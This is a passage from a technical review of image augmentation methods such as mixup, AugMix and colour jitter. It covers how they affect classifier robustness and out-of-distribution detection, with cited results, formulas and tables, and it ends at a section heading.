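Here q is a random number between 0 and 1, and each label is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If q is 0.7, a dog image blended with a cat image gets the label 0.7 "dog" and 0.3 "cat". CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and splits the label according to area, so a dog image with a quarter of its area covered by a cat patch gets 0.75 "dog" and 0.25 "cat". Both methods train the network to change its answer in proportion to the mixture, so neither teaches invariance.

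Label smoothing alters the label and leaves the image alone. It takes a small share ε from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

smoothed label = (1 − ε) y + ε/K

Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 and two classes gives an ordinary photograph of a dog the label 0.95 "dog" and 0.05 "cat". Like mixup and CutMix, it trains the network to be less confident, which affects some out-of-distribution detectors.

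### AugMix and the consistency penalty

Networks tend to memorise the corruptions they train on, so training on some kinds of blur can fail to help with others. Training on varied alterations reduces this problem, but a long chain of alterations soon makes an image unrecognisable. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues, 2019) therefore applies several short chains to an image and blends the results.

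For each training image x, AugMix creates three altered versions, c₁, c₂ and c₃. Each one results from one to three random operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colour levels, usually at a random strength. The algorithm then blends the versions with each other and with the original:

altered blend = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃

final image = m x + (1 − m) × altered blend

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1, m lies between 0 and 1, and the algorithm draws all four at random each time. The whole blend comes from one photograph, so the label stays the same, unlike in mixup.

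The algorithm does this twice per image and passes the original and the two altered images through the network. If the three predictions are p₀, p₁ and p₂, the loss is

loss = ℓ(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the predictions disagree. It compares each of them with their average M:

JS = [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)] / 3, where KL(p‖M) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / Mᵢ)

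This second term is a consistency penalty that is zero only if all three predictions are identical. The label appears only in the term for the original image, so the altered images affect training entirely through the penalty.

Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 for the original and 0.80 and 0.60 for the altered copies. The average is 0.783, the three KL terms are 0.110, 0.001 and 0.085, and JS, their mean, is 0.065. AugMix multiplies JS by λ = 12 (*How to augment your ViTs?*, 2021), so the penalty is 0.78, while the classification loss is only 0.05. Training therefore mostly brings the three predictions together. The penalty would be zero if they were all equal, for example at 0.755.

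Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption at five strengths. They removed every operation that overlapped with these corruptions, including changes of brightness and contrast, from training, so the network saw none of the 15 before the test. For a Wide ResNet, random chains of operations lowered the error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding blending lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 11.2%, so most of the gain came from the variety of altered images.

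Averaged over four kinds of network, the results were:

| Training method | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 5.4% | 29.0% |
| Cutout | 4.9% | 30.2% |
| CutMix | 5.0% | 30.3% |
| AutoAugment, without overlapping operations | 5.0% | 26.0% |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 23.5% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% |

The methods hardly differ in accuracy on clean images, so ordinary test accuracy would not have shown how much more robust AugMix makes a network. Cutout and CutMix lower the error on clean images but slightly raise it on corrupted ones. Combining good augmentations can also work less well than using one alone. Applying AugMix on top of mixup gave the Wide ResNet an error of 13.3%, higher than with AugMix alone.

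### Invariance by design, by example and by penalty

A designer can also build invariance into the network. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) calls this architectural invariance, in contrast to the trained invariance that comes from augmentation. One technique, feature averaging, can make a network invariant to quarter turns by having it process all four rotations of an image and average the results. Turning the input only reorders the four terms, so the average stays exactly the same for any image, even one unlike the training data.

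This works because the four rotations form a closed set, so applying one after another always gives one of the four. Blurring lacks this structure, since blurring an image twice makes it blurrier and no further blurring restores it. Designers therefore usually rely on augmentation, a penalty or both to handle blur, noise and weather.

Invariance learned through augmentation is less dependable on OOD images. In *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, networks trained with augmentation gave consistent answers across rotations of images from the training distribution, but on OOD images their consistency varied much more between training runs. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) reports more favourable results. Networks trained on rotated images kept some of their invariance on OOD data, and networks with built-in rotation invariance did only somewhat better.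 That difference was small compared with the gap between either kind and a network with random weights, though random weights are a weak baseline.

*On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) compared data augmentation, an invariance penalty and built-in invariance. Augmentation left large differences between the logits of transformed copies of an input, while the penalty reduced them to about the level of built-in invariance. Networks with built-in invariance still classified most accurately.

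The choice between training on transformed images and enforcing invariance as a constraint matters most when the training data contain a shortcut. In ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, colour helps to predict the label during training but is misleading in the test. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares two methods that use the same learned transformation on this dataset. Training on transformed images alone scored more than 20 percentage points lower than enforcing invariance. In AugMix the penalty added only about two points, perhaps because noise and blur do not involve such a shortcut.

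### When an alteration is safe

Training on a transformed image T(x) with the label of x makes sense only if the label is still correct. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a bird whose class changes when an augmentation changes its colours. Whether a transformation is safe depends on the classes. Recolouring is harmless if the network only has to tell cats from dogs, and turning an image upside down is harmless for most animals but makes a 6 into a 9. The strength of the transformation also matters, since a dog in a severely over-exposed image may no longer count as a dog.

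In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) state the condition in causal terms. The true rule linking images to outcomes must give the same result for an altered image T(x) as for the original x. If it does, training on altered images is statistically equivalent to intervening in how the images arise without changing that rule. This can weaken misleading correlations from a hidden common cause.

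For example, suppose that an outcome y depends on a shape feature s and a hidden cause C, and that C also affects how green the background is:

y = s + C

g = C + noise

Let s, C and the noise be independent, each with a variance of 1. The greenness g has no effect on y, but a linear regression gives it a weight of cov(g, y)/var(g) = 1/2 because g is correlated with C. If an augmentation adds random changes with a variance of 2 to the greenness, the weight falls to 1/(2 + 2) = 1/4. Stronger changes bring it closer to the correct value of zero. Randomly changing a feature unrelated to C would leave the weight at 1/2.

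Akbar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear models with Gaussian variables and unlimited data. An augmentation that preserves the outcome never makes the estimated effect of the features less accurate than training without augmentation. It makes the estimate more accurate only if it alters features that correlate with the hidden cause. The proof does not cover deep networks, but it explains why an augmentation that preserves the outcome may still not help. It does not apply to Mixup and CutMix because they change the label on purpose.

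### Better on texture and weather, not on geography or shape

In 2020, researchers disagreed about whether robustness gains on artificial corruptions carry over to natural shifts. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced several new test sets to find out. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. StreetView StoreFronts contains photographs of businesses in 20 categories. Its training images came from the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019, and each test set changed the year, the camera or the country.

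They tested style transfer, AugMix and a new method, DeepAugment, which passes each photograph through an image-processing network whose weights and activations it randomly distorts. The error rates on a ResNet-50 were:

| Training | ImageNet-R | Storefronts, same conditions | Storefronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Style transfer | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| DeepAugment | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |
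| AugMix | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |

Combining DeepAugment and AugMix reduced the error on ImageNet-R to 53.2%. The same network had an error of 7.9% on ordinary photographs of these classes, so even the best result removed only a fifth of the error that the shift added. The methods that helped with artificial corruptions also helped on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from the web, which supports the use of artificial corruptions as a test.

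None of the methods helped much on images from France, where the buildings and shop designs look different. On clothing photographs with changes in size, viewpoint, zoom and occlusion, augmentation improved results no more under these shifts than without them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that augmentation mainly reduces a network's reliance on texture, or that existing augmentations are too limited to imitate a change in building architecture.

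Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *OOD-CV*, separated the shifts more cleanly. They collected 2,632 photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars and motorbikes, and kept images in which just one property was unlike the training data. For unfamiliar shapes and 3D poses, they also divided the existing images so that training and test sets did not overlap. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 with and without AugMix was:

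| What is unfamiliar | Standard | AugMix | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.2% | 87.6% | +2.4 |
| Texture | 76.2% | 82.1% | +5.9 |
| Surroundings | 78.7% | 82.6% | +3.9 |
| Weather | 69.2% | 75.2% | +6.0 |
| Shape | 73.2% | 73.0% | −0.2 |
| 3D pose | 73.8% | 73.3% | −0.5 |

Style transfer and adversarial training, which augments the data with worst-case pixel changes, showed the same division and lost up to 2.2 points on shape and pose. Zhao and colleagues conclude that augmentation can reduce robustness to geometric changes. The results show more clearly that augmentation did not help with these changes than that it did harm. The evidence for harm is weak because the margin of error on the standard network's accuracy for shape was 1.9 points, much larger than AugMix's loss.

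A different architecture did help with geometry in a related task, estimating an object's 3D pose. A network that represents the object's geometry explicitly raised accuracy on unfamiliar shapes from 43.5% to 51.7%. When trained with AugMix, this network became more robust to changes in appearance and kept its advantage on unfamiliar shapes.

The pattern also appears in an image's frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the image, such as in brightness, and high frequencies are fine grain. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) measured which frequencies each CIFAR-10 corruption affects. Changes in brightness and contrast mainly affect low frequencies, blur and pixelation affect middle frequencies, and noise affects high frequencies.

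They then trained three types of network with AugMix, with added Gaussian noise, or with neither. The networks were more accurate when the frequencies of the training images more closely matched those of the test images. AugMix did better on contrast and defocus blur, while noise training did better on two kinds of noise. However, no single measure they tried consistently explained robustness. Frequency matching is unlikely to explain the storefront results, since the strength of each frequency reveals little about what an image depicts. Two storefronts can differ completely in design and still have similar frequency spectra.

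### What later tests add

These studies suggest that an augmentation helps most against shifts that resemble it. *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026) supports this with an experiment on two models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. One model was weakest under sensor noise, with a success rate of 40.7%, and the other under new camera viewpoints, with 39.4%. The paper tested two augmentations, laying random images over the camera picture and shifting the picture. Each transferred best to the kind of shift it most resembled, so the better choice depended on the model's weakness. Their gains did not add up when both were used together, which seemed to distort the picture too much.

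Shifting the picture is a geometric change, so AugMix's failure on shape and pose may come more from the operations it uses than from a limit of augmentation in general. But shifting an image is much easier than showing an object from behind, which requires information that a single photograph lacks.

An augmentation's resemblance to a shift does not fully explain whether it improves robustness to that shift. In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 augmentations in turn, and tested it on 17 sets of images with changed styles or added noise and blur. Stretching parts of the image along a grid, a geometric change, raised average accuracy from 38.9% to 43.0%. An elastic transform, which makes the image wavy, lowered it by 3.5 points. Longer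 training may account for part of the improvements, because each augmented training set was twice the size of the original and every network trained for 40 passes through its data.

The same experiment suggests that relying less on texture is not enough to make a network robust. Golpayegani and colleagues measured how much each network relied on shape rather than texture, using images that combine the outline of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Networks that relied more on shape usually did better on changed styles but worse on noise and blur.

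Accuracy on artificial corruptions has continued to improve. In *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on computer-generated images altered by style transfer. They reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 88.8% and 64.1% for AugMix's earlier Wide ResNet. Style transfer made the generated images less realistic by a standard measure but more useful for training. It combined well with some other augmentations but not with others.

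### A theorem about nearby copies

AugMix improves robustness to noise even though it adds none during training, so an augmentation's resemblance to the shift cannot be all that matters. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) offers a general explanation based on flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to the network's weights do not raise the training loss.

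Their main assumption is that every training image x has a surrounding ball of some radius γ > 0, and that the augmentation has a positive probability density everywhere in that ball. The argument then has three steps:

1. For a small change to the image, there is a change to the weights that has the same effect on the output. The loss is therefore low in a ball around the weights if it is low in a large enough ball around each image.
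2. Among all solutions with zero loss on the augmented data, the least flat one is at least as flat as the least flat solution for the original data.
3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on a new distribution is below a bound that shrinks as γ grows.

The bound is

error on new data < error on augmented training data + ½ Div + maxₖ √{[vₖ log(N/vₖ) + log(M/δ)] / N}

Div measures how much the original and new distributions differ, and N is the number of augmented training samples. M is the number of small regions needed to cover the space of possible weights, and vₖ measures how flexible the network is within region k. A larger γ allows larger regions, so M falls and the last term shrinks.

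The theorem only tightens an upper limit on the error, so it does not show that the error itself falls, nor does it give a lower bound. Augmentation also leaves Div unchanged. Half of Div is close to 1 when the two distributions hardly overlap, as with sharp and heavily corrupted photographs, so the limit can exceed any possible error rate. The second step compares only the least flat solutions, which ordinary training may never reach. The proofs also treat the network as linear for small changes, and the framework excludes augmentations that alter the label, such as mixup.

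The main assumption is also very hard to meet. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the ball extends in 3,072 directions. Adding independent noise to every pixel would fill it, but rotations and colour changes move an image in only a few directions. In their experiments, Yoo and Yoon check a looser condition by measuring the share of altered copies that land close to the original. The table gives this share for two datasets, and the change in error on corrupted images compared with standard training. PixMix blends photographs with patterned pictures such as fractals.

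| Augmentation | Close copies, CIFAR-100 | Change in error, points | Close copies, ImageNet | Change in error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 2.02% | −16.4 | 1.13% | 0.0 |
| RandAugment | 0.61% | −12.5 | 0.34% | −2.5 |
| PixMix | 0.12% | −23.9 | 0.54% | −7.9 |
| DeepAugment | 0.00% | +3.3 | 1.10% | −12.7 |
| Style augmentation | 0.00% | +11.9 | 0.01% | +6.2 |

"Close" means within a distance of 0.1 for CIFAR-100 and 40 for ImageNet. DeepAugment fits the theory well, since it produced close copies only on ImageNet and helped only there. But more close copies did not reliably bring larger gains. PixMix produced far fewer than AugMix on CIFAR-100 but reduced the error more, while AugMix produced the most on ImageNet but made no difference there.

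Style augmentation is another exception. It produced almost no close copies on either dataset, yet it gave the largest gain of the five, 3.9 points, on PACS, which tests a classifier on familiar objects in a new artistic style. The similarity between the augmentation and the shift explains this gain better than the closeness of the copies does.

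## What a classifier never learned or was trained to ignore

A detector that uses a classifier's features can use only the differences that those features preserve. Augmentation deliberately removes some differences, such as whether a photo of a dog is sharp or blurred. Others never reach the features because the known classes can be told apart without them. Either way, an unfamiliar image can have the same features as a familiar one, and no scoring formula based on those features can then separate the two.

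### Why invariance hides a change

Suppose augmentation has worked perfectly, so that an alteration T, such as a fixed blur, leaves the features g of every familiar image unchanged: g(T(x)) = g(x). Let s be any score computed from the features. To find the AUROC for telling sharp images from blurred ones, draw two familiar images X and X′ independently and blur the second. The AUROC is the probability that the sharp one scores higher, counting a tie as half:

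AUROC = P[s(g(X)) > s(g(T(X′)))] + ½ P[s(g(X)) = s(g(T(X′)))]

Since g(T(X′)) = g(X′), this compares s(g(X)) with s(g(X′)). These are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be higher, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

The proof does not depend on the formula for s, so it applies to the energy score, the Mahalanobis score and any future score. But it covers only the alteration T. A network that ignores blur may still produce very different features for an aeroplane. Ignoring blur might even help to detect the aeroplane, since the features of familiar images then vary less.

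Invariant features imply invariant logits, but the reverse is not true, because the final layer can ignore some of the features. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) demonstrates this by adding coordinates to a network's features without changing its predictions. The enlarged features were more sensitive to colour changes and cropping. If such a network's predictions did not depend on colour, a score computed from its logits could not detect a change of colour, but a score computed from its features might.

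### When the features change only slightly

Augmentation rarely produces exact invariance, so sharp and blurred images usually have similar features rather than identical ones. The total variation distance V measures how much two distributions differ by taking the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

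Let V be the distance between the features of sharp images and those of blurred ones. At a given threshold, a detector flags a share u of the sharp images and a share w of the blurred ones. The flagged features form one set of outcomes, so w is at most u + V, and it cannot exceed 1. The AUROC is the area under the curve of w plotted against u, which gives

AUROC ≤ ∫₀^(1−V) (u + V) du + V = ½ + V − V²/2

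The separate V after the integral is the area of the remaining strip, where w can be as high as 1. If V is 0.2, no detector can exceed 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a V of at least 0.55. Even the best possible detector may fall well below the bound. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives this derivation for telling machine-written text from human writing.

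A small V matters less if many inputs come from the same source. Chakraborty and colleagues show that when a detector judges independent inputs as a batch, the total variation distance between batches approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batch grows. A smeared lens blurs every picture a camera takes, so a day's pictures may reveal a fault that no single picture does. Batches do not help if V is 0, and they help little in finding one picture of an aeroplane among a thousand pictures of pets.

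### When an undetectable change does harm

A designer should want an AUROC near 0.5 for mild blur. The classifier gives the sharp and blurred dogs the same label, so flagging the blurred one only creates work for a person. Full-spectrum detection counts that flag as an error, while a benchmark that treats every altered image as OOD would count it as correct.

The dangerous changes are those that affect the correct label but not the features. Suppose a bird classifier has learned to ignore colour because its training images were randomly recoloured. If a bird is then recoloured to match another species, the classifier assigns the old label with the same confidence, and no score computed from the features can flag the change.

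An accurate classifier cannot be exactly invariant to a blur so heavy that it turns a photo of a cat and a photo of a dog into the same image. If it were, both sharp photos would have the same features as the blurred image, and the classifier could not tell them apart. The blur must therefore change the features of at least one photo, which gives a detector some chance of catching it.

Earlier research treated excessive invariance as a security weakness. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), Jacobsen and colleagues changed the class-specific content of digits and photographs without changing a network's hidden activations. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) cites this work as a reason to limit how insensitive a network can become. Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020 that defences against small malicious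 pixel changes can make the problem worse. They made small changes to images so that people saw a different class, but networks defended against such changes kept the original label.

One remedy is to forbid strong invariance during training. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same region of feature space as familiar ones. To prevent it, a designer can require that all pairs of inputs satisfy

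K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ D(g(x₁), g(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

where d is the distance between inputs, D is the distance between features, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower limit rules out exact invariance because different images must have different features. The upper limit keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features, which would harm robustness.

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, found that this constraint improved detection on simple datasets such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 but reduced accuracy under covariate shift. On CIFAR-100 and on images of tissue, detection did not improve significantly. They suggest that the constraint preserves features irrelevant to the task. For example, a network trained on plain digits does worse on coloured ones if its features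 have to encode colour.

### Earlier layers and separate detectors

A detector can also use information from outside the final features. If each layer receives only the previous layer's output, V can shrink from one layer to the next but never grow. A blur that does not change the final features may therefore still be easy to detect in an early layer that responds to edges.

Experiments support this only in part. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that early layers are good candidates for detecting covariate shift, but that the best layer varies with the type of shift. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) similarly found that, in a vision transformer, images of textures and artificially corrupted photographs were easier to separate in earlier layers, while the final layer was best for the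 new classes in NINCO and the artworks and other renditions in ImageNet-R.

Choosing one early layer in advance is therefore risky. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) tested pretrained models without further training and found that a single intermediate layer rarely improved on the final one. Combining several layers works better for some detectors. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, adding intermediate layers helped the nearest-neighbour score substantially but not the relative Mahalanobis score.

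Another option is to use a separate detector, which has its own model of the images and doesn't have to share the classifier's invariances. Both options bring back the conflict between detection and robustness, because they may flag blurred dogs that the classifier labels correctly.

### Features the classifier had no reason to learn

New classes can be undetectable even if nobody trained the network to ignore anything. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), and it classified 95% of test images correctly. They then showed it dogs, whose features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Any feature common to animals is enough to separate cats from vehicles, so the training task did not require the network to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

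Even if dogs overlapped completely with cats, a score could still have an AUROC above 0.5, because two thirds of the familiar images are vehicles. A score that treated everything cat-like as unfamiliar would rank all vehicles correctly and tie on the cats, for an AUROC of 2/3 + ½ × 1/3, or 0.83. It would also be useless, since it could not flag dogs without flagging cats. The total variation bound here is 0.94, so it can be quite loose.

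Li and colleagues tested four ImageNet classifiers to see whether larger networks have the same problem. For each OOD dataset, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar from unfamiliar features using labelled examples of both, which a real detector does not have. The oracle still could not fully separate them on the harder datasets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based detector, but a classifier with a curved boundary might do better.

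The features often contained useful information, but the Mahalanobis score diluted it with many irrelevant directions, which also caused much of the shortfall of real detectors. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose how many of the main directions to keep, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions depended on the dataset. Those that helped to detect ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the usual 1,000, made detection worse on textures and nature photographs. A designer therefore cannot make this choice in advance without knowing what kind of OOD images the detector will receive.

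### Doubt about the label is not unfamiliarity

Logit scores have these problems too, because the network computes the logits from the features. Li and colleagues argue that another problem is that logit scores measure uncertainty about which known label fits an image, while detection requires measuring uncertainty about whether any known label fits.

A classifier can be unsure about in-distribution images and confident about out-of-distribution ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. These photographs are in-distribution, but logit scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. ImageNet classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar photographs, and detection was close to chance. A small network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks, with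 almost the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks.

These errors are common. Across 14 classifiers and three OOD datasets, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, meaning that a threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images also accepted about two thirds of the OOD images.

### Why ensembles and Bayesian methods do not cure it

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Its members should agree on familiar inputs and might disagree on unfamiliar ones. If M networks give the predictions p₁ to p_M, with average p̄, the uncertainty of the average splits into two parts:

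H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + disagreement, where H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The average uncertainty of the individual networks estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. Disagreement between the networks estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which network is right. Suppose two networks both give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5. The total uncertainty is log 2, or about 0.69, and the disagreement is zero. If one network is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", the total is again 0.69, but all of it comes from disagreement.

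Disagreement between the two networks in an ensemble separates ambiguous pets from some unfamiliar inputs, but not from an aeroplane that both networks confidently classify as a dog, because their disagreement is then zero. The networks learn from the same images and labels, so they can both lack the same features.

Bayesian methods replace the ensemble with a probability distribution over the network's weights. Li and colleagues object that this distribution narrows as training data accumulate, so epistemic uncertainty vanishes even though the model can still receive unfamiliar inputs. They tested this with a Bayesian final layer that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks from a fixed network's features. With more training data, the model became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of an ordinary classifier.

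This experiment is a favourable case for the argument, because enough data can determine the weights of a single layer. Whole networks can agree on every familiar image and still disagree on unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement need not vanish. But ordinary training does nothing to make them disagree on the images a detector should flag.

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, point out that disagreement among M equally weighted networks cannot exceed log M. Two networks reach their limit of 0.69 when they are certain of different labels, so an even stranger input cannot score higher. They also trained five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of CIFAR-10 images and pictures of house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total uncertainty, but they did not cause systematically more disagreement than the CIFAR-10 images. In this test, the networks' agreement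 on unfamiliar images seems a bigger problem than the limit.

Ensembles can still improve detection modestly. On Anthony and colleagues' images of inked skin, using five networks instead of one raised the AUROC of the softmax score from 0.70 to 0.73 for red ink and from 0.69 to 0.72 for other colours.

Aldomà and colleagues agree with Li and colleagues that uncertainty about labels is not enough, and propose also modeling p(x), the distribution of the inputs. Li and colleagues reject that as a general solution because density scores fail in other ways.

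### How benchmark success bears on the argument

Detectors often do well on benchmarks, even though Li and colleagues call the whole approach misspecified. Separating 1,000 classes requires far more features than separating cats from vehicles, and many new classes will differ from the known ones in at least some of them. In the comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the best detectors caught almost all plant photographs but missed most of the unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set.

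As the argument predicts, Krumpl and colleagues found that performance was generally lowest on near-OOD datasets, whose classes most resemble the known ones. When they excluded the near-OOD data, the type of OOD data by itself explained only 6.59% of the variation in AUROC, while the particular pairing of network and detector explained 33.36%.

Some poor results on similar classes come from a faulty test. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) traced an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents to a mistake in the benchmark. The supposedly new class, memos, was in the training data, so the detector was right to treat memos as familiar. Removing memos from the training data and retraining the network raised the AUROC to 0.911.

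The wider problem remained after the correction. Balachandran measured how a network's features shifted when parts of the network were switched off, and used these measurements to detect new classes in 19 corrected tests. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such labels did as well. For one topic in a set of newsgroup posts, the AUROC was 0.88 with labels and between 0.51 and 0.60 without them. The information needed to detect new classes was therefore often available, but the detectors without labels could not identify which differences mattered.

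This evidence suggests that training for classification does not guarantee that the features will reveal a new class, or that a detector will weight them correctly. It does not show that detection from a classifier is misconceived. Detectors can still succeed when the new class differs from the known ones in many ways.

Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs can teach a classifier some of what it is missing, but only about inputs similar to those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, plus an extra class for everything else, using cups and skyscrapers as its examples. The extra class worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes. In a related experiment, training on outliers also lowered accuracy under covariate shift.

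### Coloured ink on skin images

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect* shows how a change can alter the features and still escape detection. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit. Similarly, most of the 40 detectors that Anthony and colleagues tested were better at detecting an unfamiliar mark if its colour resembled that of the part of the image the classifier relied on.

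In the main experiment, classifiers learned to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions using images without ink or colour charts. The lesions were reddish brown on average. For detectors that read features from the network's hidden layers, the AUROC was on average 7.1 points lower for marks that differed in colour from the lesions than for marks of a similar colour. For detectors based on the network's outputs or its last features, the drop was 1.5 points.

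The ink results alone would be weak evidence, because just 22 images contained only red ink, compared with 839 for black and 1,481 for purple. But colour charts, which appeared in many more images, showed the same tendency, and it persisted when Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the charts. They also reversed the effect in chest X-rays by darkening the heart in the training scans. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones when classifiers were trained on ordinary scans, where the heart is bright, but harder to detect when they were trained on the darkened scans.

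Classification accuracy fell by about 20 points with purple ink and 9 with black ink, so the classifier was clearly not ignoring the ink, and simple invariance does not explain these results. Anthony and colleagues found that colour differences tended to lie in directions where the features of familiar images already varied a lot. The Mahalanobis score gives less weight to those directions, so a large change of colour can add little to the distance. Balachandran attributes part of the gap between detectors with and without labels to the same weighting.

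#### Colour jitter during training

Colour jitter, an augmentation that randomly changes brightness, contrast and saturation, might seem an obvious remedy. Its effect depended on the detector, as these AUROC values for ResNet-18 classifiers show:

| Detector | Red ink, no jitter | Red ink, light jitter | Other ink, no jitter | Other ink, light jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
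| Mahalanobis | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| GRAM | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| ASH | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.43 |

Light jitter hardly affected accuracy on ordinary images, but heavy jitter lowered it by 5.5 points. Heavy jitter still helped the nearest-neighbour score, but the softmax score's AUROC for red ink fell further, to 0.58.

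The gains are consistent with the invariance argument, because jitter recolours the whole image while ink marks only part of it. A network can learn to ignore overall colour and still respond to the mark's edges. Jitter may also reduce how much the features of familiar images vary with colour, which would make a distance-based score more sensitive to an unusual mark. The losses show that an augmentation can weaken a detector even when it barely changes classification accuracy.

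#### Removing the colour-sensitive directions

A second remedy leaves the classifier alone and removes some directions from its features. Anthony and colleagues found the main directions in which the features of training images vary. They then measured how well each direction separated colour charts of lesion-like colours from other charts, and selected the five that did so best. If the columns of U are these directions and F is a feature vector, the detector uses

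F⊥ = (I − UUᵀ) F

where I is the identity matrix. For example, if the features are (3, 4) and the colour-sensitive direction is the first coordinate, the projection leaves (0, 4).

Although the directions came from colour charts, removing them also helped with ink. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC stayed at about 0.77 on red ink and rose from 0.64 to 0.76 on other colours. A score based on the size of the activations improved from 0.53 to 0.75 on other colours. But a detector called XOOD-M became worse on both groups, falling from 0.81 to 0.69 on red ink. The projection added only about two milliseconds per image.

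Only one of the 40 detectors had no drop across the three skin-image tests, and it was separate from the classifier. It uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to reconstruct each picture and measures the error pixel by pixel. This took almost five seconds per image, compared with about 12 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis score. Other separate detectors had large drops, so being separate from the classifier is not enough to prevent them.

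The projection takes much less computation, but it needs examples of unfamiliar marks, and its performance depends on how many directions it removes. Removing ten instead of five lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC to 0.54 for red ink and 0.59 for other colours. Colour charts and ink are also similar, since both add coloured objects to skin images. Li and colleagues' chosen directions transferred poorly between datasets, so directions found with colour charts may not help against an unrelated change, such as a new camera.

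## Why mixup and label smoothing weaken some detectors

Colour jitter weakened some detectors on skin images while barely changing accuracy. Mixup and label smoothing, which soften the training labels, can weaken detectors more, often while making the classifier more accurate. The clearest example is torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained image classifiers, which offers two sets of weights, v1 and v2, for many networks. The newer v2 networks are more accurate but often much worse at detecting new classes. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) traced most of the decline to softened labels and proposed two fixes.

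### A more accurate network that detects worse

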